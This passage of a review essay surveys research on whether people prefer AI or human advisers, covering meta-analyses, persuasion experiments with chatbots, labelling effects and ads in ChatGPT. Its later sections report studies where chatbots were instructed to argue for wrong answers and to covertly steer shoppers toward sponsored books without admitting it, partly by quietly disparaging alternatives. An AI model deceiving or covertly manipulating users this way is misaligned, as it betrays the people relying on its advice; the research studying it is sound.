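An effect of 0.27 would put the average response to AI above about 61% of responses to humans. When Qin and colleagues combined the other three cells, the average effect was −0.50. People still favoured AI in the first cell and humans in the other three when they split the tasks at the median rating, and when they kept only the better-designed studies.

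Results vary widely within each cell. The reported spread in the first cell implies that about one in five comparable studies would still find aversion. The framework is therefore useful for predicting the average result for a type of task, but it predicts the results of individual experiments poorly.

The personalization half of the framework also rests on fewer studies than the total suggests. Where AI seemed more capable, d was 0.70 lower for tasks that needed personal treatment, but that figure depends on the 14 samples in the film cell. Where AI seemed less capable, people were no more averse to it when the task needed personal treatment. This is compatible with people rejecting AI as soon as one condition fails. It fits less well with people adding up AI's advantages and disadvantages, because then the therapy cell, which fails both conditions, should have had the lowest score.

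Qin and colleagues also tested something close to the objective–subjective distinction. Thirteen people rated how much logical reasoning and emotion each of the 93 decisions involved. Neither rating identified the tasks on which people favour AI. Among tasks where AI seemed more capable, the average effect was 0.07 for less emotional tasks and 0.18 for more emotional ones, and either effect could be due to chance. Among the other tasks, the average was about −0.5 for both groups. People's views of AI's ability therefore seem to matter more than whether a task is emotional.

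### What the other meta-analyses found

Three other meta-analyses cover how people respond to AI compared with humans, though they concentrate on consumers. In *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela combined two decades of experiments. In *From Tools to Agents* (2025), Li, Lai and Wang looked for features of AI that make people more willing to accept it. In *Automated Versus Human Agents* (2025), Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues compared robots, chatbots and algorithms with human employees.

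| Meta-analysis | Effect sizes | People | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 442 | 82,078 | about −0.20 to −0.26 |
| Zehnle and colleagues | 440 | 76,142 | −0.21 |
| Li and colleagues | 287 | 119,358 | −0.15 |
| Gelbrich and colleagues | 943 | 281,954 | about −0.26 |

The figure for Qin and colleagues is a rough average of their four cells, weighted by the number of samples, with and without the extreme results. The figure for Gelbrich and colleagues is converted from a correlation of −0.127.

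All four averages show a small preference for humans, but they aren't independent, because they draw on much of the same literature. They also depend on which situations researchers choose to study. If more studies covered sales forecasts and fewer covered medical diagnoses, the averages would be more favourable to machines, even if nobody's attitudes were different. The variation between results is more informative. The spread in the data of Zehnle and colleagues implies that about a third of comparable results would favour AI, even though the average favours humans.

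Some of that variation depends on whether the machine gives advice or acts on its own. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl drew this distinction in a 2020 review of research on algorithm aversion. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.34 lower when AI carried out a task than when it only advised, after adjusting for other features of the studies. Their simpler comparison implies an average of roughly −0.06 for AI that advises and −0.23 for AI that acts. The full results of Zehnle and colleagues, posted online as *Descriptive Statistics*, are similar, at −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy and −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy. The average preference for human advisers over machine advisers is therefore close to zero.

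The meta-analyses' findings are less consistent for robots. Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated robots more than software, and MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives restaurant service robots as an example. Zehnle and colleagues found the opposite, with an average result of −0.83 for robots and about −0.2 for other kinds of AI, but only 13 of their 440 results involved robots. Gelbrich and colleagues, who had 264 results on robots, also found that people responded more negatively to them than to chatbots or algorithms.

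The kind of question asked probably explains part of the conflict. In some of the studies that Gelbrich and colleagues combined, participants rated how humanlike or warm the robot or employee seemed. Robots scored far below employees on humanlikeness, with an effect equivalent to a d of about −1.7, but that is little evidence about trust, because a robot isn't human. For opinions of the company, the effect was only about −0.1.

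It is also hard to say whether people behave more favourably towards AI than their attitudes suggest, because researchers define behaviour differently. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour. Li and colleagues found no clear difference at first, but lower acceptance in behaviour after adjusting for other features. Zehnle and colleagues found no clear difference, and Gelbrich and colleagues found that the preference for humans almost disappeared in behaviour. Li and colleagues counted intentions as behaviour, and only 7 of their 287 results came from real settings, so most of what they call behaviour was a choice in an imagined situation. Gelbrich and colleagues counted intentions separately and found that people clearly intended to choose humans over AI.

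Qin and colleagues also found that appreciation was stronger in countries with low unemployment. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, attributes this to less fear of being replaced by AI. Aversion was stronger in countries where more people had higher education or used the internet. These are differences between countries, so they don't show that an educated person is more averse to AI than a less educated person in the same country.

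### Oneself, a stranger or an expert

Whether a study finds that people prefer humans to machines depends on which humans it compares with the machine. Most of the 2015 forecasting studies compared a model with the participant's own judgment, most of the 2019 experiments compared an algorithm with other ordinary people, and the medical studies used doctors. The 2019 airline experiment showed how much this choice can matter.

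The psychologist Morewedge (2022), in *Preference for human, not algorithm aversion*, argues that much of what looks like dislike of algorithms is a bias in favour of oneself and other humans. He expects this bias to appear mainly when a machine threatens people's identity and when it is unclear what counts as doing well. Suppose a manager prides herself on judging job applicants. She can see that a formula does better if the company measures success only by how long new staff stay, but if success means "finding good people", she can define it by the qualities she thinks she is best at spotting.

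Morewedge's account therefore overlaps with the theories about tasks, since subjective tasks often have no agreed measure of success. But he thinks the cause is that people overrate humans. If he is right, better machines may do little to change people's preferences on these tasks, while a clear score for both the human and the machine could do more.

In *Who is the expert?*, Hou and Jung (2021) kept the decision the same and changed only how they described the human and the algorithm. One set of descriptions produced algorithm appreciation and another produced aversion, so a change of description can reverse the preference without a change of task. People's judgments of each adviser's competence statistically accounted for the results. The reversal agrees with the finding about experts in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*.

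The consumer meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues can be used to compare the two explanations across many studies. The average effect was −0.27 when the human was an expert and 0.01 when the human was not, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The averages for objective and subjective tasks, −0.19 and −0.26, could easily differ by chance.

The human alternative was an expert in 81% of the results, which helps explain the negative overall average. If half the results had involved non-experts, and the averages for experts and non-experts had stayed the same, the overall average would have been about −0.13 instead of −0.21.

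This evidence favours the comparison over the objective–subjective distinction, but it has two weaknesses as a test of the capability–personalization framework. First, a task can be objective and still need personal treatment, as a diagnosis does. Second, Zehnle and colleagues examined one feature at a time. Researchers usually compare medical software with doctors and photograph-guessing software with strangers, so an apparent effect of expertise may partly be an effect of medicine. Replacing the expert with a non-expert removed the preference for humans, but the average of 0.01 doesn't amount to a preference for machines.

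Gelbrich and colleagues included features of both the task and the comparison in the same analysis. Acceptance of algorithms was higher when the purpose was practical rather than pleasurable, by the equivalent of about 0.66 in d. It was about 0.30 lower in roles that require high qualifications, close to the gap between experts and non-experts that Zehnle and colleagues found. The amount of logical analysis the task needed had no clear effect. Both the task and the comparison therefore seem to matter. But a role that requires high qualifications usually involves harder and more serious work as well as a more expert human, so even this analysis doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

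### "Computer program", "algorithm" and "AI"

The name researchers give the machine could also affect the results. In two studies with about 1,000 people in total, Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) compared terms such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The term affected how complex people thought a system was and, in some cases, how much they trusted it. Two experiments may therefore disagree because one called the adviser an "algorithm" and the other called it a "computer".

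Across the whole literature, though, the effect of the name looks modest. The average effect was −0.24 for AI that Zehnle and colleagues classed as algorithms, −0.22 for assistants and −0.17 for systems. Differences this small can't explain why some studies find strong aversion and others find appreciation. But the comparison could hide larger effects, because researchers may use "assistant" in studies of shopping and "algorithm" in studies of finance. An experiment that changes only the word is a better test.

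Robots were the only exception. In Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, Ana Valenzuela, one of the researchers, partly attributes this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at something almost but not quite human. The other meta-analyses give this explanation mixed support. Li and colleagues found lower acceptance of AI with human features, but Gelbrich and colleagues found that people responded better to robots that looked more human and worse to chatbots that did.

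### How far the ratings explain the preferences

The capability–personalization framework's ratings may partly restate the result they are meant to explain. If coders think AI is better than humans at forecasting sales, participants probably think so too, so it would be unsurprising if they preferred AI for the job. The finding would be more useful if the coders had relied on something other than general opinion, such as the machines' measured accuracy.

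*What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) offers a rival framework with a similar weakness. In the study, 587 Americans judged 100 uses of AI, and five qualities explained over 90% of the differences in how acceptable the uses were: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. That figure is very high, but calling a use of AI risky, dishonest and of little benefit is already close to calling it unacceptable. The study also covers many uses besides advice, so its five qualities may not explain why people prefer one adviser to another.

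The framework of Qin and colleagues is less open to this objection than it first appears. Ratings of emotion and logical reasoning did not identify the tasks on which people favour AI, so not every plausible rating would have worked. The need for personal treatment is also not the same as a preference for humans, since someone could want a tailored film recommendation and think software with a record of everything they've watched would give the best one.

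Coders also gave each situation a single rating, although people may see the same situation differently. MIT Sloan gives the example of screening job applications, which a recruiter may consider impersonal and an applicant very personal, so the same task can belong in different cells depending on who answers. The ratings also don't account for what participants read in each study. Two experiments on medical diagnosis get the same capability rating even if participants in only one of them read that the machine was more accurate than doctors.

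When researchers did give people such information, the results were less favourable to AI than the framework might suggest. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 when the two performed equally well and −0.11 when the AI performed better. People responded to performance, but they did not clearly prefer the AI even when it performed better. Some of those studies presumably involved tasks that people think need personal treatment, for which the framework also predicts aversion.

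Experiments that change how people see a task avoid the problem with ratings. The dating ad presented romance as a matter of data, and the medical research described the computer's care as tailored to the individual. Such experiments provide better evidence than the meta-analysis does that people's view of a task affects whether they prefer a human or a machine, although each covers only one or two tasks.

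### Imagined choices and older machines

Most of the research asks people to imagine a situation. Few of the results in *From Tools to Agents* came from real settings. In *Not all AI is created equal*, only 5% of results came from the field, and only 12% came from studies where people had a real incentive to choose well. The proportion was higher in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, where about 30% of studies involved a real interaction.

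Incentives may matter a good deal. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.36 higher when people could earn something extra for doing well, a difference more than twice the size of the overall preference for humans in their analysis. But studies with incentives often involve forecasting and estimation, and the analysis did not adjust for every difference between those tasks and others. Zehnle and colleagues found a difference of only 0.07, which could be due to chance.

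The evidence is also old compared with the machines people now use. The newest articles in the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues date from 2022, and those in *Not all AI is created equal* from 2023. *Automated Versus Human Agents* covers studies up to June 2023. Most participants therefore judged forecasting formulas, diagnostic programs or simple chatbots, often ones researchers had invented for the experiment.

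Attitudes were already changing in that period. In the data of Zehnle and colleagues, the average effect was −0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those from 2020 onwards, and it had reached 0.02 on questions about the machine's competence and performance. Coders' ratings of what AI does well will also go out of date. If people come to think that AI is better than humans at a task, the framework predicts that the task will move to another cell. The two conditions could therefore stay true while most of the examples change.

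### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the task and the human adviser independently. Suppose some participants forecast how much money an unreleased film will take in its first week, which is an impersonal task. Others forecast how much they themselves will enjoy the film, on a scale from 0 to 100, and later watch it. The rest follows the standard advice experiment, with advice from an algorithm, a randomly chosen stranger or an experienced film critic. The table shows whose advice people would follow more closely under each explanation.

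| Question | Human adviser | If only the task matters | If only the comparison matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film's takings | Stranger | Algorithm | Algorithm |
| The film's takings | Critic | Algorithm | Human |
| One's own enjoyment | Stranger | Human | Algorithm |
| One's own enjoyment | Critic | Human | Human |

The photograph experiment used an impersonal task and a stranger as the human adviser, while the stress assessment used a personal task and an expert. Both explanations make the same prediction for each combination, so the two studies can't distinguish between them.

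The framework of Qin and colleagues complicates the test because its predictions depend on whether AI seems more capable than humans, and people may think AI is more capable than a stranger but less capable than a critic. If the coders had rated AI against a particular human instead of humans in general, the framework would predict a preference for the critic even when the task is to predict how much the film will earn. It would then differ from the comparison explanation only when a stranger predicts how much the participant will enjoy the film, which makes that combination the most informative of the four. The earlier research on recommendations from friends doesn't test this combination, because friends, unlike strangers, know a person's tastes.

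The researchers should also tell half of the participants that all the advisers have been equally accurate in the past. If a preference then disappears, it probably came from beliefs about ability; if it remains, people may care who gives the advice even when accuracy is equal. Antoniou (2025) separates these two causes in a similar way in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*. In that experiment, people evaluated answers to objective and subjective economics questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them, and did not systematically favour the human answers.

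The experiment would need only about 1,300 people. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.27 between two advisers requires about 215 people in each group, and two questions and three advisers make six groups. Giving half the participants information about accuracy, and looking for the same gap within each half, would double the total to about 2,600.

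## Whether chatbots change the answer

In most of the experiments described so far, the machine's advice was a number or a short recommendation. A chatbot also gives reasons, answers objections and can try a new argument when the first one fails. This may make it more persuasive than a forecast alone, but people also have more to check.

Chatbots are harder to compare fairly with humans. Logg and colleagues could show people the same estimate under two labels, but a chatbot and a person answering the same question write different things. If people follow the chatbot more often, they may trust machines more, or they may have read a better argument.

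### Chatbots that argue for wrong answers

Jones and colleagues used 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asked when a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half its day-10 size (the answer is day 9). Participants got about half the questions right before they received any advice.

They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, a "helpful" chatbot always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one for the wrong answer. Two of the experiments also had a "mixed" chatbot, which was right half the time. On the fifth question, the chatbot always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the chatbot's answer on the fifth question in the first three experiments, which involved 671 American undergraduates.

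| Experiment | Confidence in own answer beforehand | Learned the right answer after each question? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | 95% | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | 95% | No | 19% | – | 16% |

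People took account of the chatbot's record only when they learned the right answers. Without that feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3 could be due to chance.

The last question in Experiment 3 was always one that the participant had answered correctly, so the chatbot was arguing for a wrong answer. Feedback had taught people to trust the helpful chatbot, and 67% of them then gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Trusting an adviser with a perfect record is reasonable, but it can lead people to accept the adviser's mistakes.

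The 61% figure for the unhelpful chatbot in Experiment 1 overstates its influence. People were very unsure of their answers to the last question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. In Experiment 3, where people were confident, four known errors reduced the chatbot's success rate to 21%, which was not clearly above chance.

The hints in Experiment 3 stated an answer and gave no reasons, much like the advice in older experiments. Hints changed people's minds 17% of the time overall, and conversations did so 42% of the time. Both worked more often when the source had a good record. Jones and colleagues think people may have learned whether the source was usually right, without developing any special trust through conversation.

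Conversation helped people notice false claims. During the first four questions of Experiment 3, people without feedback who disagreed with the chatbot switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. There was no such difference with hints. But people who had resisted the unhelpful chatbot's false arguments were no more suspicious of it on the last question. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

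Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, though those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder. Nobody earned money for correct answers, so people might check a chatbot's claims more carefully when they have something to lose.

### A chatbot compared with a human adviser

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared human advisers with GPT-5, an OpenAI model. They recruited 386 adults online and paired many of them, with one person in each pair advising the other by text message. The rest got advice from the chatbot. Both kinds of adviser had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned, and everyone who received advice then learned the right answer.

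People ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with the chatbot and 65% of those with the human. These figures include questions on which the adviser and the person agreed from the start. When they disagreed in their first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, the chatbot persuaded people 83% of the time and the human 50%. This difference is an effect size of about 0.87, using the same conversion as for the bicycle study, and is roughly twice the effect of the algorithm label in the photograph experiment.

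This gap does not show that people trust machines more than humans. The researchers described both kinds of adviser only as "an advisor". Afterwards, 94% of those who had talked to the chatbot identified it as AI, so many may have guessed during the conversation. However, about half of those with a human adviser thought they had talked to an AI, and they switched answers about as often as those who thought they had talked to a person. Beliefs about whether the adviser was human or AI seem to have mattered little in these conversations, although the researchers did not assign those beliefs at random.

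The chatbot also argued better. Its messages were about four times as long as the humans', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, while humans did so in 13%. Even when arguing for the right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations and the chatbot in about 5%. One person defended a correct answer by claiming that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". The human advisers were ordinary participants, and about half the time they had to argue against their own original answer. The experiment shows that GPT-5 could out-argue untrained people on science puzzles, but not how it would compare with a physics teacher.

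### Whether a chatbot's record counts for more

In the fourth experiment, half of the advisers were right on all of the first four questions, and the other half were right on two. The table shows how often each kind of adviser changed the minds of people who disagreed with the advice. The figures for the first question come from the group whose advisers were right on two, because those advisers were as likely to be right on the first question as on the last.

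| Adviser | First question | Last question, perfect record | Last question, mixed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 74% | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 50% | 51% | 45% |

In the newer experiment, the adviser's record made a large difference for the chatbot but almost none for the human. The drop after a mixed record was 19 percentage points for the chatbot and 5 for the human. This partly agrees with Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants lost confidence in a model after seeing it perform but mostly kept their confidence in humans.

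But a perfect record also seems to have helped the chatbot, by 16 points. The 2015 experiments could not have shown this, because their models always made errors. People may therefore treat a machine's record, good or bad, as more informative than a person's. Jones and colleagues suggest that people expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, which would make its past a better guide to its future. The benefit of a perfect record is less certain than the harm from a mixed one, because the result was only borderline when the researchers compared the last question with everyone's first question.

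The human advisers' poor explanations could also account for the difference. Someone who hears a muddled argument for a correct answer may think the adviser was lucky. Participants thought that humans and chatbots with perfect records had made errors about equally often, but they gave only the chatbot credit for being more reliable. An experiment in which humans and chatbots send identical messages could separate these possible causes.

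Although people penalized the chatbot more for errors, the chatbot with a mixed record was at least as persuasive as the human with a perfect one. People can lose trust in a machine sharply and still trust it at least as much as a human.

### Chatbots against skilled human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with people who are good at arguing in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their first study, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or a chatbot, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the policies, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

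The debaters, the best human advisers the researchers could find, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The chatbots raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 8.2 points more than untrained people, so the skill of the human adviser matters.

Much of that advantage seems to come from how much information a chatbot can supply. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the chatbots began replying almost at once and averaged 294 words. In a second study, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the chatbot that had beaten them, and it still beat them by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the chatbot's replies to human length and speed, its lead disappeared.

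This suggests that people in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues may have followed the chatbot mainly because it gave them more information. But Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had not asked for advice, and political opinions differ from questions with a right answer. Professionals who give written advice also usually have more than 95 seconds to write it.

### Separating the text from the label

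Researchers can test the effects of the text and the label separately by putting false labels on some of the advice. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this with answers to health questions such as what to do for burns. Health professionals wrote some of the answers, and GPT-4 wrote others of similar length. Each of the 142 participants read six answers from only one of these sources, three labeled as coming from professionals and three as coming from AI. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

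| Who wrote the answer | Labelled as a professional's | Labelled as AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

People trusted GPT-4's answers slightly more than the professionals' answers under either label. But labeling an answer as AI lowered trust by more than twice that difference. So when the labels were accurate, people trusted the professionals' answers more, at 4.01 to 3.87. The results were similar for general information, symptoms and treatments.

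Part of GPT-4's small advantage may reflect readability more than trust. On the questionnaire, participants rated whether the information seemed reliable and impartial, but also whether it was clearly structured and easy to understand, and they praised AI for using simpler words. Two researchers had also removed any GPT-4 answers that did not match the professionals' well enough, so participants did not see its worst mistakes.

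Labels have a similar effect on judgments of writing. In *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026), 556 people compared passages from a book by the French writer Raymond Queneau, which retells one short story in many styles, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. They chose GPT-4's version as the better match for the style 55% of the time with no labels, 48% with accurate labels and 62% when the researchers swapped the labels. Judging literary style differs from deciding whether to follow advice, but this study, unlike the health survey, included a condition without labels. It shows that people can prefer a machine's text and then lose that preference when they learn who wrote it.

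### Legal and medical advice

The same thing happened with legal advice. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) asked 100 people in the UK to read advice on 18 traffic, planning and property cases, half of it written by lawyers and half by ChatGPT. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each piece.

| What participants knew about the source | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
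|---|---|---|
| Nothing about which source wrote each piece | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| The true source of each piece | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People who didn't know the source preferred ChatGPT's advice to the lawyers'. A second experiment with 78 people found the same preference, with average ratings of 7.08 for ChatGPT and 6.82 for the lawyers. When people knew the source, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They rated the lawyers' advice 0.56 points higher than the group that didn't know the source, and ChatGPT's 0.19 points higher. Knowing that advice came from a lawyer seems to have made people more willing to act on it, but not enough to make them prefer it.

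In a third experiment, 110 other people distinguished the two kinds of advice more often than they would have by chance. Some participants who weren't told the source may therefore have guessed it, so hiding the label may not fully remove its influence.

Willingness to act on advice is also a poor guide to its quality. In one case, a man had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted this name and explained what the section supposedly prohibited. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained what that law said instead. Someone without legal training would struggle to see that the lawyer's answer was more useful. The comparison also depends on only three lawyers, who were unpaid and had to keep their advice short, and one of them co-wrote the paper.

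Earlier medical studies seemed to conflict. According to Schneiders and colleagues, one team found that people often preferred a chatbot's answers to those doctors had posted on a public forum, because the chatbot's seemed better and more empathetic. In other research, people considered medical advice less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI had been involved, even if a doctor had supervised it. In a study of 1,183 people, participants preferred a doctor working alone to one helped by AI, and liked AI alone least.

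These findings conflict less than they seem, because the forum study compared what chatbots and doctors wrote, while the others tested how people react when they know AI was involved. A patient may well prefer a chatbot's explanation of a rash and still want a doctor to be responsible for the diagnosis.

### When people think the chatbot is human

Labeling advice as human or machine could matter more when the advice contradicts a strong belief. People may suspect a human adviser of having an agenda, or feel embarrassed to admit to one that they were wrong. If so, a chatbot should be more persuasive when people know it is a machine.

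*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people who believed a conspiracy theory or another claim that most experts reject. All talked to GPT-4o, which tried to change their minds with facts and evidence. The researchers told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert.

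Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other claims by about 5. Neither the label nor instructing the chatbot to write more like a human made a detectable difference. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the chatbot worked by assembling relevant facts, and that a human expert who could present the same facts should do equally well.

The test of the label was weaker than the number of participants suggests. Of the people told they were talking to an expert, only 45% later clearly described their partner as human, and 21% suspected an AI. The rest didn't write enough to tell. The results stayed the same when the researchers left out those who had detected the AI, but people who see through a deception may differ from those who don't.

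In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result with beliefs about COVID-19. They had people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccines talk to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which was labelled as either a human or an AI. To make the human label convincing, they delayed the replies, added spelling mistakes and ran the experiment only in office hours. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 13 points among people who thought they were talking to a human and by 7 among those who knew it was an AI, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

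The researchers had excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have made the remaining human-label group more trusting. But this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Among the roughly 180 people who remained in that group, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by an average of 13 points. If the 87 had changed their minds only as much as the AI group did, including them would have reduced the average fall to 11 points, still 4 more than in the AI group. The gap would have disappeared only if the excluded people had become about 5 points more confident in the theory.

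Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues. Health may matter more to people personally than old conspiracy theories such as those about the Kennedy assassination, and people may have become warier of chatbots by the time of the later experiment. The experiments also labelled the human differently. Boissin and colleagues described an expert, while Ballot and colleagues described a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The meta-analysis of consumer research described earlier found that people prefer humans mainly when the human is an expert, so the human label should have helped less in the COVID-19 experiment. It helped more, which suggests that those participants were reacting against the AI instead of deferring to human expertise.

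Their ratings support this. People thought the chatbot was less neutral when they knew it was an AI, which is the opposite of what the machine heuristic would predict. This difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for much of the gap in persuasion. However, people gave these ratings after the chatbot had argued against their beliefs, so some may have called it biased because it disagreed with them.

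Doubts about a chatbot's neutrality also appear to make it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers led some people to see a chatbot as politically biased before it challenged their misconceptions. Those who got the strongest version of this treatment rated the chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive than others did, but their general trust in AI chatbots was only 0.10 standard deviations lower.

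## Whether people act on the distrust they state

People are using AI more while thinking worse of it. InternetUA's *Користувачі дедалі критичніше ставляться до ШІ, але частіше ним користуються* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that half of US adults say they use chatbots, a much larger share than in 2023, and that a quarter use one every day. ChatGPT reached an estimated billion monthly users in May 2026. Yet more US adults expect AI to be bad for them personally than good, and more expect it to be bad for society than good.

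Some people use AI despite being unwilling to trust it. In the 47-country survey described earlier, 66% of people used AI regularly and over half were unwilling to trust it, so at least 16% must have been in both groups. Beyond that minimum, the users and the critics could be different people.

### The "trust paradox"

In *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”* (2023), Kreps, George and colleagues looked for this pattern in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They showed 1,008 Americans descriptions of AI in cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance and social media moderation. The descriptions also varied in how accurate the system was, how much control humans kept and who regulated it. After each one, people rated their support for that use of AI and their trust in it from 1 to 5.

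Support was higher than trust in all five areas. The gap was largest for police surveillance and smallest for social media, but always close to 5% of the scale. The published results imply averages of about 3.5 for support and 3.3 for trust, a difference of roughly 0.17 standard deviations. Raising a system's accuracy from 85% to 99% changed either rating by about twice that much.

"Paradox" is a strong word for this result. Both averages were above the middle of the scale, so the typical participant mildly trusted the technology and supported it a little more. The gap between trust and support was about the same for systems under full human control as for fully autonomous ones, so it does not seem to come from handing decisions to a machine. Kreps and colleagues asked whether people supported a use of AI, not whether they would use it themselves.

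A second experiment tested five possible reasons for supporting AI, and four helped to explain people's attitudes: a fear of missing out, a belief that the benefits outweigh the risks, a belief that AI works efficiently, and confidence that later versions will be safer. But these four reasons were related to trust in almost the same way as to support, so they can't easily explain why support and trust differ.

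### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising is a useful test of whether distrust of companies affects behaviour because it gives people a specific reason to doubt an adviser's motives. Ipsos' *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more* reports that 63% of US adults thought ads in AI search results would make them trust the results less. Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* breaks this down into 27% who agreed strongly and 36% who agreed somewhat, and reports that 24% disagreed.

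EMARKETER's *Ads in AI Search Results Would Undermine Trust* (2026) reports a poll of 1,085 people taken on 27 and 28 January 2026. ChatGPT had no ads yet, so people were predicting their own reactions. The question also named the harm, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. A matching question about ads in ordinary search engines would have shown how much of the concern was about AI.

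OpenAI began showing ads to some American ChatGPT users on 9 February. Its *Тестирование рекламы в ChatGPT* (2026) says the ads appear only on the free plan and a cheap plan called Go, carry a "sponsored" label, stay separate from the answers and do not influence them. Free users can turn the ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day. In late March the company reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said few users dismissed the ads. It then announced tests in eight more countries.

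This seems to contradict the poll, but OpenAI has an interest in the result and did not publish the figures or explain what it had measured. The ads may also have been milder than people expected. Someone who told Ipsos that ads would lower their trust may have imagined a company paying to change the answer, whereas OpenAI promised to keep ads separate from answers. In August, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that OpenAI was choosing ads by the topic of the current conversation and no longer used past chats, as it had in its first test.

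Clicks on ads are also a poor measure of trust. Search Engine Journal reports that some early advertisers on ChatGPT had a click rate of about 0.91%, against an average of 6.4% for Google Search. But people may ignore an ad because it is irrelevant to them, and MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) suggests that many of the ads were. People can also ignore the ads and still trust ChatGPT's answers.

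The introduction of ads by OpenAI could provide better evidence, because Americans had them months before people in Britain or Japan. If ads reduce trust enough to change behaviour, use of the free plan should have grown more slowly in the United States than in those countries after February, or more Americans should have paid to avoid the ads.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot that has something to sell

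In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what happens when advice includes advertising. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500, and told them they would receive it. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running one of five leading language models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books shown to each person as sponsored, so the sponsored books should have suited people as well as the others.

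There were five versions of the shop:

- The search page put sponsored books at the top without saying so.
- The neutral chatbot also put them first, but described every book in the same way.
- The persuading chatbot had instructions to steer people towards the sponsored books and not to admit it.
- The labelled chatbot had similar instructions, but the researchers warned people that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
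- The subtle chatbot had instructions to persuade people without their noticing.

Afterwards participants said whether they had noticed any bias. They also chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. The researchers then told them the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let them choose again.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book at first | Kept it after learning the purpose |
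|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Subtle chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

If people had ignored the promotion, about 20% would have chosen a sponsored book. Results did not differ clearly between the search page and the neutral chatbot, so talking to a machine was not enough to change people's choices. Instructing the chatbot to persuade did change them, with an effect size of about 0.94 compared with the search page, using the same conversion as for the bicycle study.

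The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but they also discouraged people from choosing the others. They added warnings to their descriptions of unsponsored books or described them in a few flat words. These two habits were most closely associated with people choosing a sponsored book. They are also hard to notice, because a reader who sees a dull description cannot tell that the chatbot could have written a better one.

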